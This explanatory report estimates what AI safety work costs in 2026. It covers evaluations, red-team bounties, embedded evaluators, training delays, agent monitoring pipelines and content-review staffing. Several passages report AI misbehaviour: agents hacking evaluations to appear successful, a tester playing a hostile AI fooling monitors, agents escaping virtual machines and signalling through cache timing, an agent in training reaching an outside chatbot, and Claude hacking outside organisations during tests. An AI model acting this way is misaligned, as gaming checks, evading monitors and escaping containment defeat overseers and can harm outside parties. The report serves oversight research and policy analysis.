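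Running the model can be the cheapest part of testing. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in areas such as coding and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Long tasks cost much more, because an agent may work for hours and has to keep reprocessing its earlier work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for compute from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in July 2026. That would pay for about 326,000 runs at $1.84 each, but only 6,000 if each cost $100.

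Human comparison groups are expensive because people must be paid for every hour they spend on a task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. *HCAST* (Rein, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of tasks for which METR collected 563 human attempts, totaling more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts would cost more than $150,000.

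The cost of timing people on test tasks rises as models improve. The length of task that the best models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If evaluators kept timing the same number of people on tasks at the limit of what models can do, their wage bill would grow eightfold in a year. For some of METR's latest tasks, the time a person would need is an estimate, which is cheaper than paying people to finish the tasks but less certain.

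AI hasn't yet replaced the experts who design the tests. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. People are also needed to check results, because agents cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that appeared to have completed long tasks but had hacked the evaluation. An evaluator who trusted the automatic score would have overestimated what the agents could do.

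Tests of biological misuse often need volunteers as well as a model. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. The participants were biology experts and students. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Outside biosecurity experts helped design the tasks. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from the model, too small to be conclusive.

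A larger study might have given a conclusive result, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many participants. Laboratory trials, where participants carry out procedures instead of answering questions, also need equipment, materials and supervision.

The following example adds up the cost of an agent evaluation and a small biology study. All prices and quantities are invented. The evaluation has 100 tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours, and the study has 100 participants.

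| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the agent tasks | 100 tasks × 20 hours × $150 | $300,000 |
| Human comparison group | 100 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $100 | $240,000 |
| Model runs | 100 tasks × 10 attempts × $20 | $20,000 |
| Checking the runs for cheating | 1,000 attempts × 0.5 hours × $100 | $50,000 |
| Participants in the biology study | 100 people × 8 hours × $100 | $80,000 |
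| Experts to design and grade the biology study | 400 hours × $150 | $60,000 |
| Total | | $750,000 |

Model runs make up less than 3% of the total. If each attempt cost $500 instead of $20, the runs would cost $500,000 and the total would rise to $1.23 million. Testing the next model would be cheaper because the developer could reuse the agent tasks and the human times. It would pay again for the runs, the checks and perhaps the biology study, for a total of about $210,000.

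OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so the whole $750,000 would have been 0.15% of that. Ten evaluations of this size, covering other dangers, would have cost 1.5%. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $750,000 every eight minutes.

### Paying people and programs to attack

Companies can pay red-teamers by the hour or, through a bug bounty, by results. A company can offer a high maximum bounty and still pay little if nobody succeeds. To test the first version of Anthropic's filter against chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting past it on ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found such a method.

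Anthropic then opened a demonstration of an improved version to the public for a few days in February 2025, with a top prize of $20,000. By its own account, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four passed every level. The company paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time. Experts hired at $150 an hour would have cost ten times as much. The test was cheaper because 335 participants were unpaid, and a company can't count on so many volunteers for every model. OpenAI offered $25,000 that year for a method of defeating its biology safeguards.

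A small paid team with good access can also find a lot. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published the results of three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's monitors. Both exercises turned up new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. At $300,000 a year per person, the salaries come to about $17,000 for the first exercise and $35,000 for the second.

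In the Anthropic exercise, a tester standing in for a hostile AI disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the tester had planned the attacks in private notes that the monitors could not read. With access to those notes, the monitors would have caught the tester almost immediately, so METR judged that current models would find the same attacks very hard.

OpenAI has moved much of its red-teaming from people to models. It says teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside its research systems or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The company used a vast amount of compute for these attacks after the Hugging Face breach, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It had left a few connections open for uses such as logging, and the attacking agents found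 vulnerabilities in almost every one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some agents escaped the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and that others passed messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

This kind of testing requires less spending on wages and more on compute, and OpenAI hasn't said how much it costs. Companies may also need to check past tests. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At ten minutes a run, one person would have needed nearly 12 working years to read them all, so Anthropic presumably used programs to read most of them.

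### Who pays the outside evaluators

METR spent $8.2 million in 2025 and took in $13.6 million, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page in Impala's charity database. OpenAI expects to spend $8.2 million on compute in less than an hour and a half. But in the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, nearly nine times its 2025 spending.

Most of METR's money comes from donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. The UK government's AI Security Institute has also contributed, and METR earns a small part of its income by giving technical advice to the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts what it calls significant free use of the companies' models.

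Those free tokens cost the developers money but don't appear as spending in METR's budget. They also make METR somewhat dependent on the companies it assesses, since a developer could stop providing them, or withdraw access to unreleased models, without breaking any funding agreement.

METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It has since hired more, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to find enough researchers despite the money it has raised, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports. Evaluators need many of the same skills as researchers at AI developers, which can offer shares in a fast-growing company.

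Governments fund some evaluators directly. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an annual budget of £66 million (more than $80 million) and had over 100 technical staff. Congress gave the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million in 2024. The UK institute had about eight times as much public money, although most of the largest developers are in the United States.

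### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees work laptops, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Six people are a fifth of the staff METR had in April. METR's donors pay the six employees' salaries.

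Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator on the highest tier, can also publish without approval, but Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers that something is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

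Even permitted redactions can remove a lot of evidence. METR spent August 12 to October 29 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The redactions included METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers could see METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

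OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, each for a narrower job:

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | First phase |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
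| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No length announced |

Apollo's work adds up to two person-years, or about $600,000 at $300,000 per person-year. OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with tools and compute for their tests. It also plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

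OpenAI lets the assessors see some of the same material its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics object mainly to what the arrangements leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four firms seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though thezvi considers such checks the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

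Too little time on site can also weaken an investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A few more weeks for three people would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

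### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In its review of that argument, dated October 20, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

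METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In an earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

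Anthropic's effort may therefore have been enough for the models it had in July but not for their successors. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as those capabilities grow unless the safeguards also improve. Running more of the same tests wouldn't fully answer METR's objection, because METR doubted that the methods could detect the problem. Anthropic would have to pay for better methods, and their cost is much harder to predict than that of another thousand runs.

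### Months or days for testing

Evaluators need time as well as money, and competition pushes companies to give them less time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from several months. One person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said that testers had six months and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

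OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. Automation can save time without losing quality. A program can run a thousand attempts overnight that would take a team weeks. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. If a tester needs two months to think of a new way to make a model misbehave, running the old tests faster won't cut that to a week.

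The accounts come from people involved in the process, so they are good evidence that some testers had less time, but weaker evidence that the tests missed anything. By late 2026 OpenAI had tightened its process again. It now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, along with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

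### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed work on their most capable models in 2026:

| Developer | What it postponed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
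| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 28 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days |

OpenAI's first pause, which lasted two weeks, followed the Hugging Face breach and August 7 tests in which Astra did so well that the company couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them with its own attacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold after the pause, while smaller runs and tests continued. Many of the chips were therefore probably still in use, so the pause probably cost less than leaving them all idle for two weeks.

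The second pause began after an agent in training that should have had no internet access reached another company's chatbot. When OpenAI restarted on October 1, it cut its training systems off from the live internet. Its agents now train on stored copies of web pages, which OpenAI had to collect and index. Unlike the pause, the stored copies are a lasting expense.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would use the delay to protect its model weights and improve alignment. The delay didn't follow a particular incident. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If 100 people earning $1 million a year each spent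 six weeks on this work, their pay would total about $11.5 million, more than METR spent in all of 2025.

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can use the model for safety, security and alignment research immediately. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The rule has the same problem as counting safety compute, because Anthropic itself decides which projects are safety research.

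Outsiders can't easily verify the six-week delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. But Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the company probably did postpone something. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

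### Why delay can cost more than any test

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than the testers and machines do, because it holds back revenue from the entire product. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10% (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks later would forgo about $775 million, roughly a thousand times the cost of the $750,000 evaluation. One extra day of testing would cost about $18 million in revenue, so a developer has a strong reason to hurry its evaluators even if it is happy to pay them well.

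The loss could be far smaller, since Anthropic can use the freed chips to serve customers and may make up some of the lost time later. It could also be larger if customers left for a rival and didn't come back. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

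Mythos is the clearest case of a developer giving up a lead. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but at first offered them only to selected partners, so that the partners could fix their software before others could use such models to attack it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Amodei wrote that the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was defending Anthropic against criticism and had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but the four-month wait for general release is on the public record.

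Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day the training delay was announced. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches notes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It shows only that any worry was too small to outweigh the buying.

A developer that slows down alone bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry and can take its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if they did. A joint delay would cost each company less because none would fall behind the others.

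A delay by one company may also achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of waiting. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and other developers haven't stopped their training. If the delay did cost $775 million, each day gained would cost about $260 million to $390 million.

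That price accounts for only one benefit of the delay. Postponing training also gives Anthropic time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve the next model's training data. Spending six weeks fixing known weaknesses could reduce the danger even if the capabilities arrived on the same day. Without that work, the delay would achieve little beyond the 2 to 3 days.

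## Human reviewers compared with the number of users

Once a model is on sale, people have to judge the very few cases that filters can't settle. At Anthropic, whose figures are the most detailed, people review roughly one in every one to two million records of its own agents' activity. For customers' conversations, the public mostly sees counts of bans and police referrals, which don't show how many people did the reviewing.

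### From flag to decision at Anthropic

In August 2026, a monitor screened more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's internal agents and blocked one in 47,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is about 690 blocks a day.

Mint reports that the second monitor, which reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for another automated review, which passes about 50 of them to people. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must read 50 to 100 million a week.

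| Stage | Transcripts per week |
|---|---|
| The monitor reads | 50 million to 100 million (calculated) |
| The monitor flags | About 100,000 |
| People read | About 50 |

One person could review the 50 cases in 25 hours, at half an hour each. Reading every flagged transcript would take Anthropic about 280 reviewers, assuming each spends five minutes per transcript and reads for six hours a day, or 360 transcripts a week. The reviewers would have to understand research code, so suppose each costs $300,000 a year. The total would be about $83 million a year, or 0.2% of the company's current compute spending. Anthropic could afford that, but it may see little point in it, since most of the flags are presumably false alarms. It would also be hard to find 280 people with the right skills.

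Each automated stage can also discard a real case. If the monitor flags 90% of dangerous transcripts and the automated review forwards half of those, people see only 45%. Anthropic tests its monitor on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misbehaving agent might do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often the monitor flags these attacks but not how often they reach a person. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), couldn't supply the missing figure. It describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report.

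Anthropic has also searched old transcripts for incidents that its monitors missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found four cases of models reaching the open internet. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 380 working years to read the 9.2 million, so Anthropic used its own models for most of the work. The company didn't find one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August.

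From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers could not receive flags from any of the roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude scan the stored conversations, and staff then read 62 high-risk ones that hadn't come from red-teamers. They found no practical help for an attacker.

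Customers' conversations go through a different system. Since June 2026, Claude has rated many of them for possible harm immediately after answering, and it gives each flagged conversation a category and a priority. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Claude Fable 5 these ratings catch 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

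Even a 1% false alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. If 100 out of a million conversations are seriously harmful, and Claude flags 94 of those and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for each harmful conversation it catches. Anthropic can reduce the number people review by starting with the most urgent, but then it relies on a model's judgment of what is urgent.

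Some business customers now do the human review themselves. Under a system that Anthropic opened for testing in November, customers keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, and their own security teams look into suspicious patterns. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the text, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer gains privacy but pays for the storage and the investigators. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

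### Bans, reports and police referrals at OpenAI

In ChatGPT, classifiers and other automated tools flag accounts or conversations, and a trained reviewer reviews each one in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass it on. Investigators examine a small number of cases in depth, and mental health experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal against a ban, which adds to the reviewers' work.

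OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, complains that the company gave no baseline, such as the number of conversations flagged or the total for an earlier quarter. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, provides a rough one. In the summer of 2025, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. The current rate of about 800 a year is roughly 27 times the top of that range. ChatGPT's audience grew by only about half in that time, so OpenAI has probably lowered its threshold for calling the police, improved its detection, or both.

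Even so, 200 referrals in a quarter is about two a day, or one for every 6 million weekly users. Each can take a lot of work, and a mistake can do serious harm. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who was held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations about killing his son. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his side of the exchange.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that the company sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, from January to June 2026. That is about 700 a day. Ten people could check them all if each read 72 a day, but at five minutes a case that would take six hours, and nobody should read such material for that long each day. The page also lists 794 government requests for user data, but not the number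 of reviewers.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight of automated tools but doesn't give the number of people who provide it. The letter accompanies OpenAI's report under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that makes online services disclose how they moderate content. According to the letter, OpenAI may take several actions against one piece of content and report each separately, and it reports warnings to users as suspensions. The number of actions can therefore be much higher than the number of people who lost access.

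OpenAI's threat reports describe fewer cases in more detail. The February 2026 report covered banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence campaigns, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). These cases show that investigators are at work, but outsiders can't calculate a rate from them.

More figures may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't promised to include bans, error rates or referrals by country. OpenAI is also leaving more decisions to software. ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation by itself if a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

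Automatic filters can help when a human reviewer would respond too late. Fox News describes a case in which OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages about self-harm but the conversations continued, because moderation at the time looked at content afterwards. More reviewers would have shortened the queue, but a filter can respond during the conversation. OpenAI says it now has filters that do this.

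Users' reports also need review, and OpenAI may have neglected them. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers about suicide and eating disorders, using a form that OpenAI offered as part of its compliance with the DSA. It received no response to 19 of its 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This was a poor result, although with so few reports the true response rate could have been as high as 25%, and a reviewer may have read some of them without replying.

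### How much a reviewer can read

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The totals aren't directly comparable, because a monthly total includes people who open the app only once a month. Either company would need a very large staff to read more than a small fraction of what its users write.

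Suppose ChatGPT has a billion conversations a day (an invented figure, less than one per weekly user), and each reviewer again reads 72 a day. The costs below assume $50,000 a year per reviewer, including managers and office space.

| Reviewers on duty | Conversations read in a day | Share of all conversations | Weekly users per reviewer | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,200 | 1 in 139,000 | 12 million | $5 million |
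| 1,000 | 72,000 | 1 in 13,900 | 1.2 million | $50 million |
| 10,000 | 720,000 | 1 in 1,390 | 120,000 | $500 million |
| 40,000 | 2.9 million | 1 in 347 | 30,000 | $2 billion |

OpenAI would need nearly 14 million people to read every conversation. No developer will attempt that, and most users wouldn't want one to, so the number of reviewers depends mainly on how the company ranks the conversations its filters flag. If filters flagged one conversation in a thousand and people read every flagged conversation, OpenAI would need about 14,000 reviewers. If people read only one flagged conversation in 2,000, as Anthropic's staff do with internal agents, seven reviewers would be enough.

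Seven reviewers would surely be too few for ChatGPT. Anthropic's agents mostly write code for one company, while ChatGPT's users include children, people in despair and criminals, and a reviewer may need to read weeks of messages to tell a novelist from someone planning an attack. Still, the gap between 7 and 14,000 shows that the ratio of users to reviewers is a poor measure of review quality. A company with an excellent ranking system and one that ignores most of its flags could both report the same low number.

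### The comparison with social media

Social media companies have employed moderators for much longer than AI companies. At a U.S. Senate hearing in January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at the company and that it had spent about $5 billion on this in the previous year. This spending was 3.7% of Meta's 2023 revenue. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, also said that 40,000 people did this work at his company, and that it expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024.

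The DSA requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each EU language. In the first round, in autumn 2023, TikTok reported 6,125 moderators and X reported 2,294.

| Company and staff counted | People | Users | Users per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety and security worldwide | 40,000 | 3.2 billion a day | 80,000 |
| TikTok, trust and safety worldwide | 40,000 | 1 billion a month | 25,000 |
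| TikTok, moderators for EU languages | 6,125 | 136 million a month in the EU | 22,000 |
| X, moderators for EU languages | 2,294 | 112 million a month in the EU | 49,000 |

These figures predate TikTok's announcement that it would cut several hundred moderation jobs in Britain and Germany as software takes over more of the work. The EU ratios also make coverage look better than it is, because they include moderators who work in English even if those moderators spend most of their time on posts from outside Europe. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compared reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from late 2024 and early 2025, found much less moderator coverage in smaller languages.

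ChatGPT's search service alone had about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, according to Travel Tomorrow. To match X's ratio of reviewers to users, OpenAI would need about 2,500 reviewers for that service, and to match TikTok's it would need about 5,400. The stricter reporting rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has formally designated them. OpenAI's report for 2025 cites the articles that apply to ordinary online services.

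OpenAI could reasonably object to either ratio. A post on TikTok can reach millions of strangers, so removing it quickly protects all of them, and any of them can report it. A conversation with a chatbot usually has one reader, which limits how far harm spreads but also means that no bystander will notice a problem. A chatbot's developer also has an advantage over a social network, because its own model writes half of the conversation. It can train the model to refuse, or block an answer before anyone reads it, while a social network has to deal with whatever its users upload. Some of what Meta spends on moderators therefore corresponds to what OpenAI spends on training and filters. Human review also intrudes more on a private chat than on a public post.

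Definitions also differ. Meta's 40,000 people include engineers who protect accounts against hackers, and many moderators at both Meta and TikTok work for contractors. By the companies' own figures, spending per person is about $125,000 at Meta and $50,000 at TikTok, which suggests that they were not counting the same things.

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, reports a combined cost line called "infrastructure and trust & safety", which came to about $900 million in 2024, or a quarter of revenue. Most companies would count much of that as the cost of running servers, and investors can't tell how much of it pays for moderators. Roblox isn't large enough in Europe to fall under the stricter rules, so it reports on its moderation there once a year instead of twice, according to *Roblox's EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report (2025) Is Live*. If an AI developer added a similar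 line to its accounts, readers couldn't tell from it how much the company spent on safety, because the line could rise by half just from buying more chips.

### Outsourced labelling and its pay

The people who label examples for training filters often earn very little. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. It paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Some told *Time* that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift and that the work had mentally scarred them. Sama disputed the number of passages and said that counselling was available. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

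The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. At the reported wages, the workers would have taken home $21,000 to $32,000 of that. OpenAI could have paid them ten times as much for less than $300,000 extra. The low pay saved almost nothing by the standards of an AI developer, and the filter would have looked cheap in a safety budget.

Some of this work now pays far better. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said in 2025 that its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average. But these experts mostly teach models to do skilled work, so their higher pay is weak evidence of what people earn for reading violent or abusive text.

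The workforce has also grown. Anthropic's feedback platforms had 50,000 people, more than nine times the number of employees the company had in September 2026. The Next Web reports that outside vendors vetted them and that most could hold open-ended conversations with Claude. If each of the 133 million exchanges took five minutes and cost Anthropic $20 an hour, the year's total would be about $220 million. Both assumptions are guesses, but that total is significant compared with the estimated $390 million of safety compute in the first half of 2026. However, this feedback serves both safety and usefulness, like other instruction training, so at most part of its cost counts as safety spending.

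### Grok, Character.AI and Tumbler Ridge

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center could not tell how many of the images were made without consent.

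Critics blamed a lack of safety staff. xAI had reported only four people working on safety in mid-2025, and CNN found that three members of the safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal. Both facts are well documented. CNN also cited an unnamed source who said that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator, which is plausible but unconfirmed. xAI's layoff of roughly 500 annotators in September 2025 is weaker evidence of thin safety staffing, because their main job was to teach Grok, not to moderate it.

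More reviewers would probably not have stopped the images. Grok made about 4.6 million images of all kinds in those 11 days. If a reviewer took 30 seconds for each and worked six hours a day, xAI would have needed about 580 people to look at them all, and many victims' pictures would have been public before anyone reviewed them. xAI instead limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. A larger safety team might have persuaded the company to do this before launch, or the company might have rejected its advice.

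Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had about 20 million monthly users and about 130 employees in 2024. If every employee had reviewed conversations full-time, each would have had to cover more than 150,000 users. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that it had knowingly offered children a dangerous product.

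On the day the lawsuit became public, Character.AI wrote that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the past six months. The boy had died nearly eight months earlier, so the company may have had nobody in those jobs at the time. The company's own statement is the best evidence of thin staffing. The lawsuit was mostly about the product's design. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before a court had decided whether the design or anything else caused the death. Character.AI's strongest response was again a change to the product, a November 2025 ban on open-ended conversations for users under 18.

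OpenAI's reviewers noticed the danger before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, the company's automated tools flagged the future shooter's account for descriptions of gun violence, and several of the people who reviewed it urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it and closed the account, according to Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. The shooter opened another account and killed eight people in February 2026. Mint reports that OpenAI says it would refer the account to the police today. A bigger review team would have made no difference unless the leaders had also lowered the threshold for calling the police, a change that costs little.

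Nobody can rerun these cases with a larger staff to see whether the harm would still have happened. The public also hears about understaffed companies mainly after a disaster, and seldom about equally small teams that had no disaster or large teams that missed something. A company that hires few safety staff may also ignore their warnings, so the same attitude could explain both the thin staffing and the harm. A company could provide better evidence by doubling its reviewers for some languages but not others, then publishing how many serious cases reviewers missed in each group of languages.

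## Surveys of companies that build on other firms' models

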